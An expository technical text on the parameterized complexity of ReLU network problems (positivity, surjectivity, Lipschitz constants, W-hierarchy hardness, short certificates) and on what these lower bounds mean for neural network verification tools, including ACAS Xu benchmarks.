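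The opposite pairing would put the problem one level lower in the W-hierarchy. In a monotone formula with odd t, the lowest level consists of ANDs. If exactly k variables are true, an AND of more than k variables is always false. In an antimonotone formula with even t, an OR of more than k negated variables is always true. Either way, the lowest level needs only gates with at most k inputs. The monotone and antimonotone collapse theorem of Downey and Fellows, which *Model-Checking Problems as a Basis for Parameterized Intractability* strengthens, places these versions in W[t−1].

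### One layer of neurons per level of the formula

The construction starts from a monotone t-normalised formula with variables z₁, …, z_n, where t is even. The network has k inputs, and each input gives the index of one true variable. For every input x_c and every variable z_i, three neurons in the first hidden layer produce a spike p_(c,i). This spike has the same shape as the node spikes in the clique network, equals 1 at x_c = i and is zero unless x_c is within 1/8 of i.

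The labels can be the numbers 1 to n. The clique network needed a Sidon set because its single hidden layer could only test sums of inputs, but here the later layers can combine the spikes directly. Froese and colleagues describe this proof as conceptually much simpler than the one for two layers.

The second hidden layer evaluates the lowest ORs. For an OR called D, let S_D be the sum of the spikes p_(c,i) over all inputs x_c and all variables z_i in D. Two neurons give the value

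δ_D = max(0, S_D) − max(0, S_D − 1) = min(1, S_D).

The cap at 1 stops one clause from making up for another that is unsatisfied. For example, the inputs 1 and 2 do not satisfy (z₁ ∨ z₂) ∧ (z₃ ∨ z₄). The two clauses have S_D values of 2 and 0, which add up to 2, the same total as for two satisfied clauses. With the cap, the total is 1.

The next layer evaluates ANDs. If an AND combines m ORs with values δ₁, …, δ_m, its value is

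max(0, δ₁ + … + δ_m − m + 1).

This is 1 if all the ORs have value 1, and it is 0 if any of them has value 0. The following layers alternate between ORs and ANDs in the same way. The output layer evaluates the top AND without applying the maximum, so with m now the number of ORs at the top level, the network's output is

f(x) = δ₁ + … + δ_m − m + 1.

One hidden layer decodes the inputs, t − 1 hidden layers evaluate the lower levels, and the output layer evaluates the top level, so the network has t + 1 layers.

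For the example formula F, the network has one input, nine neurons in the first hidden layer and four in the second. Its output is

f(x) = min(1, p₁ + p₂) + min(1, p₂ + p₃) − 1,

where p_i is the spike at i.

| Input x | Value of z₁ ∨ z₂ | Value of z₂ ∨ z₃ | Output f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In general, if the formula has a solution with k true variables, the network outputs 1 when its inputs are the indices of those variables. For the converse, suppose f(x) > 0 for some real input x. Each x_c is close to at most one integer, so at most k variables have a positive spike. We set these variables to true. Every OR at the top level has a positive value, because otherwise the sum would be at most m − 1. A positive OR has at least one positive input, and a positive AND has only positive inputs.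 Following the positive values down to the spikes shows that the chosen variables satisfy the formula. There may be fewer than k of them, if some x_c is not close to any integer or two of them are close to the same one. But a monotone formula stays true when more variables become true, so we can set arbitrary others to true until there are k.

Homogenisation again removes the biases by adding one input y, so the network has d = k + 1 inputs. Biases in the first hidden layer become multiples of y, as before, and those in later layers become multiples of |y|. Two extra neurons per hidden layer supply |y|.

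### What negated variables require

Antimonotone formulas need a different construction because choosing too few variables now makes the formula easier to satisfy. At the input x_c = 1.5, for instance, every spike for x_c is zero, so the input makes no variable true. Two inputs that name the same variable cause the same problem. For odd t ≥ 3, Froese and colleagues therefore add two kinds of terms to the output:

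- For each input x_c, the sum of its n spikes, which is 1 only if x_c is one of the integers 1 to n.
- For each pair of inputs, min(1, |x_c − x_c′|), which is 0 if the two inputs are equal and 1 if they are different integers.

Partly selected variables cause another difficulty. An AND of negated variables has the value max(0, 1 − S), where S is the sum of the spikes for those variables. If one variable's spike is 1/2, the AND can still equal 1/2, and two such ANDs can add up to a fully true OR.

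This happens for the formula (¬z₁ ∧ ¬z₂) ∨ (¬z₁ ∧ ¬z₃) with k = 1. Making z₁ true falsifies the formula. But at the input 1 + 1/16, the spike for z₁ is 1/2, so both ANDs have the value 1/2 and the OR has the value 1. The term that checks the input is also 1/2. If the output layer combined the OR and this term as in the monotone case, the output would be 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 1/2, even though the nearest variable, z₁, is not a solution.

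The construction therefore requires every term to be almost 1. Let ε = 1/(M + 1), where M is the largest number of inputs of any OR in the formula. The output is now the sum of all terms, minus the number of terms, plus ε. No term exceeds 1, so the output is positive only if every term is above 1 − ε. In the example, M = 2 and ε = 1/3. The output at 1 + 1/16 becomes 3/2 − 2 + 1/3 = −1/6, while the output at the correct input 2 is 1/3.

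The ANDs in the middle layers need the same sharpening. Their value becomes

max(0, (δ₁ + … + δ_m − m + ε)/ε),

which is positive only if every OR below has a value above 1 − ε. An OR with such a value has at most M inputs, so at least one of them is above (1 − ε)/M = ε. For an AND at the lowest level, a value above ε means that it contains no selected variable. Such a variable would have a spike above 1 − ε and would push the AND below ε. A positive output therefore gives k different variables that satisfy the formula.

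### Surjectivity and Lipschitz constants

Surjectivity of ℓ-layer networks is also W[ℓ−1]-hard, by the same argument as for two layers. When x = 0 and y = 1, no input represents a variable and the homogenised network has a negative output. In the monotone case this requires at least two ORs at the top level, so we repeat one if necessary. Approximating the maximum over a polyhedron within any factor is also W[ℓ−1]-hard, even on a box where every input is between 0 and n + 1.

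For the exact Lipschitz constant, a satisfying assignment has to create a steep slope. In the monotone case, Froese and colleagues add an input y and replace the cap at 1 in the top-level ORs by a cap that rises with y:

h(x, y) = Σ_j min(S_j(x), U·max(0, y)).

Here S_j is the j-th OR's sum before the cap, and U is larger than any slope of the S_j. If x encodes a solution, all m sums are positive, and for small y > 0 every term equals U·y, so the slope in the y-direction is m·U. If there is no solution, then at every x at least one S_j is zero. Each of the other terms contributes a gradient of norm at most U, so the Lipschitz constant is at most (m − 1)·U.

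For the formula F, U is 648, and the Lipschitz constant is 2·648 = 1,296 for every p. For z₁ ∧ z₃, which can't be satisfied by setting only one variable to true, U is the same but the constant is only 648. For antimonotone formulas, the network first subtracts 1 − ε from each sum and includes the extra terms for the inputs. Computing the L_p-constant of an ℓ-layer network is therefore W[ℓ−1]-hard for every p in (0, ∞].

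The hardness proof for approximation within any factor uses one more layer, the final ReLU from the 3-layer proof. So for ℓ ≥ 3, approximating the L_p-Lipschitz constant of an ℓ-layer network within any factor is W[ℓ−2]-hard.

### Questions that are easy with one hidden layer

Three other questions have fast algorithms for one hidden layer but become hard with two. The table gives their complexity with respect to d.

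| Question | One hidden layer | 3 layers | ℓ ≥ 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the output ever non-zero? | polynomial time | W[1]-hard | W[ℓ−2]-hard |
| Is the function non-convex? | polynomial time | W[1]-hard | W[ℓ−2]-hard |
| Do two inputs give the same output? | FPT for a ReLU layer without an output layer | W[1]-hard | W[ℓ−2]-hard |

The 2024 test for the zero function by Froese and colleagues covers bias-free networks with one hidden layer, and Stargalla and colleagues covered biases. In the absolute-value form used earlier,

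f(x) = a·x + c + Σ κ_i·|u_i·x + b_i|,

the function is zero everywhere exactly when a, c and all the κ_i are zero, because bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel.

By the same formula, f is convex exactly when no κ_i is negative. The signs of the individual output weights do not determine convexity. The earlier example max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₂) has a negative output weight but is convex, because its last two terms add up to −x₂, which is linear. The function |x₁| − |x₂| has a coefficient of −1 and is not convex.

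With two hidden layers, a test for either property would detect a coloured clique. The Lipschitz proof uses the function max(0, g(x)), where g is the clique network with output bias 1 − T. If there is no clique, this function is zero everywhere and therefore convex. If there is a clique, it has a bump and is not convex, because a convex function that is bounded above on the whole space must be constant.

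For ℓ ≥ 3, it is also hard to check whether an ℓ-layer network computes a specified function, even if that function isn't zero. This holds for any family of functions, one for each input dimension, for which we can quickly construct ℓ-layer networks. Adding a hard ℓ-layer network to one of these gives a network that computes the original function only if the added network computes zero. For 2-layer networks, we can check in polynomial time whether two networks compute the same function by subtracting one from the other and testing for zero.

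Deciding whether a given 3-layer network computes the same function as some 2-layer network is also W[1]-hard. In a 2-layer network, a bend continues along its entire hyperplane, so with two or more inputs the network cannot compute a nonzero function that is zero outside a bounded box. The function max(0, g(x)) therefore has a 2-layer equivalent exactly when it is zero everywhere.

For injectivity, let f be a positivity network with input x. Froese and colleagues add an input t and build a network that outputs x together with

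h(x, t) = t − 2·max(0, t) + 2·max(0, t − f(x)).

Since x is part of the output, two inputs can give the same output only if they have the same x. If f(x) ≤ 0, h increases with t, with slopes 1, 3 and 1 (or just 1 if f(x) = 0), so different values of t give different outputs. If f(x) > 0, h falls between t = 0 and t = f(x), and both t = −f(x) and t = f(x) give the value −f(x). The new network therefore fails to be injective exactly when f is positive somewhere. For the six-node graph with the triangle 1, 4, 13, the clique network satisfies g(1, 4, 13) = 1, so the inputs (1, 4, 13, −1) and (1, 4, 13, 1) both give the output (1, 4, 13, −1).

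The new network has one more layer than f, so deciding injectivity for networks with three or more layers has no FPT algorithm in d unless FPT equals W[1]. Froese and colleagues contrast this with an FPT algorithm for 2-layer networks, but the 2024 algorithm applies to a single ReLU layer whose neurons are the outputs. It does not cover 2-layer networks with an arbitrary output layer, because that layer can destroy injectivity. For example, the pair max(0, t), max(0, −t) determines t, but its sum |t| does not.

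### A short certificate for 2-layer networks

These results are all lower bounds. For an upper bound, Froese and colleagues proved that positivity, surjectivity and the Lipschitz problem for 2-layer networks are in W[P], as are zonotope non-containment and norm maximisation over zonotopes. A problem is in W[P] if every yes-instance has a certificate of at most ρ(d)·log N bits that an algorithm can check in ρ(d)·poly(N) time. This length limit is much stricter than in NP, which allows certificates of polynomial length. An activation pattern takes one bit per neuron, so it is too long to serve as a W[P] certificate.

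Their certificate describes a linear region by d + 1 of its corners. Some regions are unbounded and may have no corners, so the proof first cuts them off with a box large enough to meet the interior of every region. Each corner is then the intersection of d hyperplanes, chosen from the n hyperplanes of the neurons and the 2d sides of the box. A list of d(d + 1) hyperplane numbers therefore specifies the d + 1 corners. For a million neurons and ten inputs, this takes 110 numbers of 20 bits each, or 2,200 bits, while an activation pattern takes a million bits.

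A checking algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the corners by solving systems of linear equations.
2. It takes the average of the d + 1 corners. If they do not all lie in a common hyperplane, this point is in the interior of the region.
3. It runs the network at that point to find the active neurons, and from them the affine function on the region.
4. It answers the original question for this region, using a linear program for positivity or the norm of the gradient for the Lipschitz constant.

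One corner is not enough to identify a region, because several regions can meet there. For |x₁| − |x₂|, all four quadrants meet at the origin. If the box has sides at −3 and 3, the corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3) average to (1, 1), which lies inside the upper right quadrant. In that quadrant the function is x₁ − x₂, and a linear program finds inputs where it is positive.

Froese and colleagues leave open whether 3-layer positivity is in W[P]. One obstacle is that a neuron in the second hidden layer can have a different hyperplane in each region of the first layer, so the neuron's index alone does not specify a hyperplane. A two-stage certificate appears to overcome this. The first d + 1 corners identify a region of the first layer, which lets the checking algorithm compute the second layer's hyperplanes inside that region. Another d + 1 corners then identify a region of the whole network.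 Repeating this for each hidden layer would put positivity in W[P] for every fixed number of layers. Froese and colleagues use a similar layer-by-layer certificate for deep networks with one input, but the extension to more inputs is an inference from their proofs, not a published theorem.

### Completeness and conversion to fewer layers

Even for two layers, the gap between the lower and upper bounds is wide. Positivity is W[1]-hard and in W[P], but Froese and colleagues do not know whether it is W[2]-hard or in W[t] for any t. As a first step, they suggest trying to show that it is in Th[t], a class defined like W[t] but with threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs true if enough of its inputs are true, so it resembles a neuron more than an AND or OR gate does.

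The paper's central open question is whether ℓ-layer positivity is complete for W[ℓ−1]. Hardness is already proved, so only membership remains to be shown. If the problem is complete, each additional layer raises its complexity by exactly one level of the W-hierarchy.

Completeness would also limit how quickly an algorithm can convert deep networks into shallower ones. Suppose that for some ℓ ≥ 3 an algorithm could turn every ℓ-layer network into an equivalent (ℓ−1)-layer network in g(d)·poly(N) time. The number of inputs would stay the same, so this would be a parameterised reduction from ℓ-layer positivity to (ℓ−1)-layer positivity. If (ℓ−1)-layer positivity is in W[ℓ−2], then ℓ-layer positivity would be too, so such an algorithm could exist only if W[ℓ−1] = W[ℓ−2].

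For ℓ = 3, exact conversion fails for a simpler reason, because no 2-layer network computes the bump function. But the completeness argument would also rule out conversions that change the function and preserve only whether it is ever positive. For deeper networks, the argument would apply even where an equivalent network with fewer layers exists. That network would sometimes be too large to write down in FPT time, or too hard to find.

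## September 2026: deep networks with one or two inputs

The bounds in the input dimension d hold for a fixed number of layers and a growing number of inputs. The September 2026 version of the paper by Froese and colleagues also covers networks with a fixed number of inputs and growing depth. With a single input, enumeration takes n^(ℓ−1)·poly(N) time, which is polynomial for every fixed number of layers ℓ. But if the depth is unbounded, positivity is NP-hard even with one input. So unless P equals NP, no algorithm can decide positivity for networks of unbounded depth in polynomial time for every fixed d.

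Deciding positivity for networks with one input is W[t]-hard for every t when parameterized by ℓ. Under the ETH, no algorithm solves this problem in ρ(ℓ)·N^o(ℓ) time for any function ρ, so enumeration is again close to optimal.

### Packing several choices into one number

The proof reuses the formula network from the results for three or more layers. That network takes the indices of the k true variables as inputs and evaluates a t-normalised formula. A network with one input has to get all k indices from a single number, so Froese and colleagues number the variables from 0 to n − 1 and use the indices as the digits of that number in base n. The first k hidden layers extract the digits, one per layer, and the formula network then takes them as its inputs.

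To extract a digit, the network counts how many thresholds the number has reached. For a threshold θ, two neurons compute an approximate step function,

σ_θ(x) = max(0, 2(x − θ + 1/2)) − max(0, 2(x − θ)).

This function is 0 up to θ − 1/2, rises to 1 at θ and stays there. For whole numbers x, it is 1 if x ≥ θ and 0 otherwise, since x is either at least θ or at most θ − 1.

With ten variables, k = 3 and the input 472, the first hidden layer has the thresholds 100, 200, …, 900. Four of the nine step functions equal 1, so their sum is the first digit, 4. Another neuron passes on the input, and subtracting 4·100 leaves 72 for the next layer.

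| Hidden layer | Number to decode | Thresholds | Sum of the steps | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 472 | 100, 200, …, 900 | 4 | 72 |
| 2 | 72 | 10, 20, …, 90 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1, 2, …, 9 | 2 | 0 |

The subtraction needs no extra layer because it is affine and can go into the weights of the next layer. Each later layer also needs one neuron for every digit already found, to carry it forward. Digits are never negative, so the maximum with zero leaves them unchanged.

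The formula network now receives 4, 7 and 2, which set z₄, z₇ and z₂ to true. For the formula (z₂ ∨ z₅) ∧ (z₄ ∨ z₇), both clauses have the value 1 and the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The input 135 makes only the first clause true, so the output is 0.

The formula network has t hidden layers, so the whole network has ℓ = k + t + 1 layers, or six in the example. Since t is a constant, ℓ is bounded by a function of k, as a parameterised reduction requires. The reduction works for every t, so the problem is hard for every level W[t]. In the results for the parameter d, by contrast, the fixed number of layers limits the depth of the formula and therefore the level.

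### Inputs that are not whole numbers

Between whole numbers, the step functions can give fractions. At 399.75, the step at 400 equals 1/2, so the first "digit" is 3.5. The remainder is 399.75 − 350 = 49.75, so the second digit is 4.5, as is the third.

The reduction does not have to exclude such inputs. The earlier proof showed that if the formula has no solution with k true variables, the formula network is never positive for any k real inputs. The digit layers therefore only have to be correct for the numbers that encode solutions, and what they compute at 399.75, −3 or a million does not matter. In the example, 3.5 and 4.5 are too far from any index to select a variable, so the output is −1.

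### Maxima, Lipschitz constants and short certificates

Adding a final ReLU, as in the earlier proofs, gives the same hardness for deciding whether a one-input network computes a non-zero function, and for approximating its maximum or its L_p-Lipschitz constant within any factor. With one input, the L_p-Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope for every p.

As an upper bound, Froese and colleagues proved that, with one input, positivity and the Lipschitz problem are in W[P] with respect to ℓ. Every linear region is then an interval, and a certificate can describe it by two choices per hidden layer, one for each end. Each end either stays where it was after the previous layer or moves to the point where some neuron of the current layer switches on or off.

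For the double tent t(2t(x)), consider the region from 1/2 to 1. In the first layer, the first two neurons narrow the line to the interval from 0 to 1. In the second layer, the neuron with preactivation 2x − 1 moves the left end to 1/2, and the right end stays at 1. A checking algorithm then runs the network at the midpoint, 3/4, to find the active neurons and the affine function 2 − 2x.

For a network with 100 hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, such a certificate takes 200 choices of 10 bits each, or 2,000 bits, while an activation pattern takes 100,000 bits. Positivity with one input therefore lies in W[P]. It is also hard for every level below W[P], but Froese and colleagues do not prove that it is W[P]-hard.

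### Surjectivity needs a second input

With one input, surjectivity is easy at any depth. A network f is surjective exactly when its bias-free version f₀ takes both signs. For a single input, positive homogeneity leaves f₀ only two free values:

f₀(x) = x·f₀(1) for x ≥ 0, and f₀(x) = |x|·f₀(−1) for x < 0.

So f is surjective exactly when f₀(1) and f₀(−1) are non-zero and have opposite signs. An algorithm can check this by running the bias-free network twice.

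The hard instances of positivity therefore cannot be reused here. Removing their biases turns every step function into max(0, 2x) − max(0, 2x) = 0. The spikes in the formula network also cancel, so f₀ is zero everywhere and the network is never surjective.

With two inputs, surjectivity is NP-hard, W[t]-hard in ℓ for every t, and not solvable in ρ(ℓ)·N^o(ℓ) time under the ETH. The second input, y, comes from homogenisation, which turns the candidate 472 into the direction (472, 1) in the plane. A bias-free network can behave differently in each direction of the plane, whereas a line has only two directions.

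The homogenised network h must again have the mirror symmetry h(−x, −1) = h(x, 1). Spikes have it because their neurons would cancel without the maximum in the ReLU. The neurons that extract the first digit would not cancel, since a step function would give 2(x − θ + 1/2) − 2(x − θ) = 1 and the neuron that passes on the input would give x.

Froese and colleagues therefore make these functions return to zero beyond the range of valid inputs. For three decimal digits, every step in the first layer falls back to 0 between 1,000 and 1,000.5. The neuron max(0, x) becomes

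max(0, x) − max(0, 2(x − 1,000)) + max(0, x − 2,000),

which rises to 1,000 and returns to 0 at 2,000. (The paper gives the slope of the falling side as −2, but it is −1.) Without the maximum, all contributions now cancel, and nothing changes for inputs up to 1,000. Beyond that point the digits are wrong, but wrong digits cannot make the output positive unless the formula has a solution.

As before, h must also be negative somewhere. Froese and colleagues use the point (0, 1), where every digit is 0. For formulas with negated variables, the output there is negative for k ≥ 2 because the digits are equal. For formulas without negations, the output may not be negative if z₀ occurs in every clause. Adding an unused variable and calling it z₀ fixes this without affecting whether a solution exists. The output at (0, 1) is then negative as long as there are at least two ORs at the top level.

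### Depth and dimension together

Under the ETH, no algorithm runs in time N^o(d) for a fixed number of layers ℓ, or in time N^o(ℓ) for a fixed number of inputs d. These bounds do not show that enumeration's exponent, (ℓ−1)d, is necessary when both ℓ and d grow. An algorithm with running time N^O(ℓ+d) would be consistent with both bounds, because its exponent grows linearly with d for fixed ℓ and linearly with ℓ for fixed d. With 101 layers and 100 inputs, ℓ + d is 201, while (ℓ−1)d is 10,000.

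The two bounds rule out N^o((ℓ−1)d), but this result alone does not exclude an exponent of ℓ + d. Froese and colleagues define o((ℓ−1)d) so that the exponent must become negligible compared with (ℓ−1)d along every sequence of networks in which (ℓ−1)d grows without limit. The sum ℓ + d does not meet this condition, because for 2-layer networks (ℓ−1)d is d and ℓ + d is d + 2.

Distributing the k digits over d inputs also rules out a running time of N^O(ℓ+d). Each input then carries about k/d digits, and the network extracts digits from all inputs in parallel, which takes ⌈k/d⌉ hidden layers. The total is ℓ = ⌈k/d⌉ + t + 1. The table shows the result for k = 100 and t = 2.

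| Inputs d | Digits per input | Layers ℓ | ℓ + d | (ℓ−1)d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 103 | 104 | 102 |
| 4 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 108 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 23 | 120 |
| 25 | 4 | 7 | 32 | 150 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 104 | 300 |

With about √k inputs, both d and ℓ are proportional to √k, so (ℓ + d)² is proportional to k. An algorithm that decides positivity in ρ(ℓ, d)·N^o((ℓ+d)²) time would solve the formula problem in ρ′(k)·n^o(k) time, for some function ρ′. The ETH rules this out. In particular, under the ETH, no algorithm for positivity has an exponent of order (ℓ + d)^1.99.

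Since (ℓ−1)d is at most (ℓ + d)², the exponent of enumeration grows at most quadratically with ℓ + d. The theorem shows that no algorithm can improve on quadratic growth in general, but it does not determine the constant factor, so an exponent of (ℓ−1)d/2 remains possible.

The theorem as stated also uses only networks with about as many inputs as layers. But in the last column of the table, (ℓ−1)d stays within a constant factor of k however the digits are divided. The same argument should therefore show that the exponent must also grow in proportion to (ℓ−1)d for other relationships between d and ℓ, such as d ≈ ℓ². This inference from the construction is not a published corollary.

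### How many bits the numbers need

Digit extraction needs much longer numbers than the 2-layer clique reduction, whose labels do not grow with the clique size. The inputs to digit extraction go up to n^k − 1 and its largest threshold is (n − 1)·n^(k−1), which takes about k·log₂ n bits. For 1,000 variables and k = 10, that is about 100 bits, more than the 53 significant bits of a standard 64-bit floating-point number. The clique reduction's labels for 1,000 nodes take 30 bits.

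Two changes to the construction suggest that the long weights are avoidable and only the long input is essential. The first is an inference from the proof by Froese and colleagues. Since the digit layers only have to be correct for inputs that encode solutions, the code can leave gaps between valid numbers. Write the digits 4, 7 and 2 after the point in base 20:

x = 4/20 + 7/400 + 2/8,000 = 0.21775.

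Multiplying by 20 gives 4.355, so the digit is 4 and the remainder is 0.355. Multiplying the remainder by 20 gives 7.1, so the next digit is 7, and 0.1·20 = 2 gives the last digit. Because every digit is at most 9, the remainder is always below 1/2, so a step that rises between 3.5 and 4 is steep enough. Every layer can use the thresholds 1 to 9. For n variables the base is 2n, the weights in the digit layers grow only like n², and the number of layers does not change. Positivity with one input should therefore stay W[t]-hard in ℓ even if all weights are polynomial in n.

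The second comes from *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2025), which encodes an ordinary satisfiability problem in a deep network with any fixed number of inputs. All weights and biases come from one finite set that does not depend on the formula. The encoding uses a folding function S. In one version, S rises from 0 to 1 on the first third of [0, 1], stays at 1 on the middle third, and falls back to 0 on the last third. A number in the first third stands for false and one in the last third for true, and applying S gives the number for the next variable. For example, 0.3 stands for false, S(0.3) = 0.9 for true, and S(0.9) = 0.3 for false again.

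Feischl and colleagues built these networks to study numerical integration. Under a stronger version of the ETH, they showed that no algorithm has a generally better convergence rate than random sampling. One version of their network is zero on the whole real line if the formula is unsatisfiable and positive somewhere if it is satisfiable. So positivity with one input is NP-hard even with weights from a fixed finite set, though they do not state this. Their construction does not prove W[t]-hardness in ℓ, because the depth grows with the number of variables n, not with a small parameter k.

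In the folding network, the inputs that encode a given assignment may fill an interval only 3^(−n) long. If the input has far fewer than 1.6n bits, none of its possible values may lie in that interval. The need for many bits is unavoidable, because a single input with b bits has only 2^b possible values, and a program can try them all. For a network with one 8-bit input, 256 runs settle whether the output is ever positive, however deep the network is. In general, d inputs of b bits take 2^(bd) runs. The NP-hardness for few inputs therefore disappears when b and d are fixed, although the guarantee then covers only the rounded inputs.

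In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), Jia and Rinard proposed this approach for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. They add a layer that rounds the inputs to a finite grid and verify the network by running it on every grid point. Since the deployed system would include the rounding layer, the guarantee would hold for every sensor reading. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends the idea to the closed loop of aircraft and controller by rounding the system's state instead.

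Low precision does not help in this way when the number of inputs can grow. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer proved in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) that reachability with linear constraints remains NP-complete when the network computes in fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic. Their reduction from 3-SAT has one input per variable and uses only the constants 0, 1/2 and 1. The gadget meant to force each input to 0 or 1 appears to have a sign error, but max(0, 1/2 − |x − 1/2|) works with the same constants.

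For a formula with m clauses, the arithmetic needs about log₂ m bits before the binary point, because one neuron adds up all the clause values. A million clauses need about 20 bits. A deeper network could combine the clauses in pairs and keep every sum small, so the problem should stay NP-hard even at a fixed small bit width, though this conclusion is again an inference.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves a PSPACE-hardness result that seemed to show that quantisation makes verification harder. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and it includes NP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase in hardness to the specifications, which can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. Their own results show that these specifications are not enough by themselves, because verification with them is still NP-complete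 if the network is already quantised. The PSPACE-hardness also depends on writing the bit width in binary, so that a short instance can require arithmetic with exponentially many bits.

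## What the lower bounds mean for verification tools

A verification tool is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether a network satisfies a property. The lower bounds apply to every complete tool. Yet several tools check some networks within minutes, even when the worst-case bound on the number of linear regions is extremely large. Tools differ mainly in whether they examine every linear region among the permitted inputs.

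### Listing regions and pruning with bounds

Exact reachability tools come closest to the enumeration algorithm. They push the set of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer, storing it as a star set, which is an affine image of a polyhedron. If a neuron is active on one part of the set and inactive on another, the tool cuts the set in two and continues with both parts. At the end it has one set for each linear region that the permitted inputs meet. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, has an exact mode of this kind (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and can construct the complete set of unsafe inputs from the full list. Polyhedral marching, which Vincent and Schwager introduced in 2021, produces a similar list by starting in one region and stepping across its walls into the neighbouring ones.

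Branch-and-bound tools are designed to avoid checking every activation pattern. They compute an upper bound on the output over the whole input set and stop if the bound proves the property. Otherwise they split the problem, often by fixing one neuron as active or inactive, and bound each part.

One bound can cover several regions. On the interval from 0 to 2, the tent function is x − 2·max(0, x − 1), which has two linear regions. Since max(0, x − 1) is at least (x − 1)/2 everywhere, the output is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. This gives the exact maximum without examining the two regions separately. α,β-CROWN computes such linear bounds for whole networks and tunes slopes like the 1/2 by gradient ascent. *Clip-and-Verify*, a paper by its developers Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, reports that the tool won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

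Sometimes the first bound is too weak. Take

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The difference z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the best linear upper bound on max(0, z) in this range is (z + 1)/2. The resulting bound on the output is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. Splitting on the neuron fixes this. If it is inactive the output is x₂, and if it is active the output is x₁, so both parts have the maximum 1.

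Mixed-integer solvers carry out the same kind of search with general-purpose optimisation software. For a neuron y = max(0, z) with z between l < 0 and u > 0, the solver uses the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a),

where a is 0 or 1. The value a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0. If the solver lets a take fractional values, the permitted pairs (z, y) form a triangle, and its upper side is the linear bound from the example. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also splits on neurons, and postpones each split until it needs it.

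The ETH lower bound on running time also bounds the number of nodes in all these searches, because each node takes polynomial time, whether the tool propagates bounds or solves a linear program. No polynomial-time bounding method and no rule for choosing the next neuron can keep the search tree below ρ(d)·N^o(d) nodes on every 2-layer network.

On easy questions, however, the two approaches can need very different amounts of work. With ten inputs, the earlier network that adds up max(0, x_i − x_j) over all pairs i < j has 3,628,800 regions. A tool that lists regions has to go through all of them to prove that the output is never negative. A bounding tool can prove this in one step, because every neuron's output is at least zero and every output weight is positive.

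### Exact Lipschitz solvers

The Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm over all regions, so an exact solver might seem to need the full list. But Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, showed that branch and bound works here too. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, extended the method from ReLU to all continuous piecewise linear activations. The algorithm keeps a collection of polyhedra that can still contain the steepest region, and repeats the following steps:

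1. It takes the polyhedron with the largest upper bound on the gradient norm and splits it on a neuron that may switch there.
2. For each part, it checks which other neurons may still switch. If none can, the network is affine on that part, and the algorithm computes the norm exactly.
3. Otherwise it lets the slope of every undecided ReLU range from 0 to 1 and multiplies the weight matrices with interval arithmetic. This gives a range for each gradient entry, and from these ranges a new upper bound.
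4. It discards every part whose upper bound is below the largest norm found so far.

A user can stop the computation at any time and still get valid lower and upper bounds. The table gives the running times Splittgerber measured on a desktop computer for computing the L_2-constants of ReLU networks trained on three public datasets. The bound on the number of regions is the product of the hyperplane bounds r(n, d) over the hidden layers.

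| Training data | Inputs | Hidden layers | Upper bound on regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 11 | 12, 12 | 1.7 × 10^7 | 37 seconds |
| Abalone | 9 | 16, 16 | 2.6 × 10^9 | 21 seconds |
| Bike sharing | 13 | 20, 16, 8 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 10.9 hours |
| Wine quality | 11 | 24, 24 | 5.0 × 10^13 | unfinished after 12 hours |

The bound predicts running time poorly. It is about 150 times as large for the abalone network as for the small wine network, but the abalone computation was faster. Splittgerber suspects that more complex data lead to a more finely divided function. Doubling the width of the wine network still raised the running time from 37 seconds to more than 12 hours.

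Restricting the inputs to a small box also shortens the computation, because the box meets fewer regions. In a version of the larger wine network that uses GroupSort, an activation that sorts small groups of values, the global Lipschitz constant is 4.23, and computing it took about six minutes. When every input is between −0.1 and 0.1, the constant is 3.32, and computing it took 5.1 seconds. The smaller constant also gives a larger certified radius, but only inside the box.

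Fast approximations can dangerously underestimate the Lipschitz constant. LipSDP, a method based on semidefinite programming, is supposed to return an upper bound. On the bike-sharing network, however, its solver did not converge properly, and one variant returned 5,895, while the exact value is 10,802. Anyone using 5,895 would certify a robustness radius nearly twice as large as the true constant justifies.

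### ACAS Xu

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system on which Katz and colleagues tried out Reluplex. Each of its 45 networks has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so d = 5, n = 50 and ℓ = 7. The enumeration bound is

n^((ℓ−1)d) = 50^30 ≈ 9.3 × 10^50.

Using r(50, 5) = 2,369,936 for each layer lowers the bound to 1.8 × 10^38. A computer that handled a billion regions per second would still need more than 10^21 years.

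Yet three tools in the 2025 competition solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the time limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and refuting 47 with counterexamples. In the original experiments, times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

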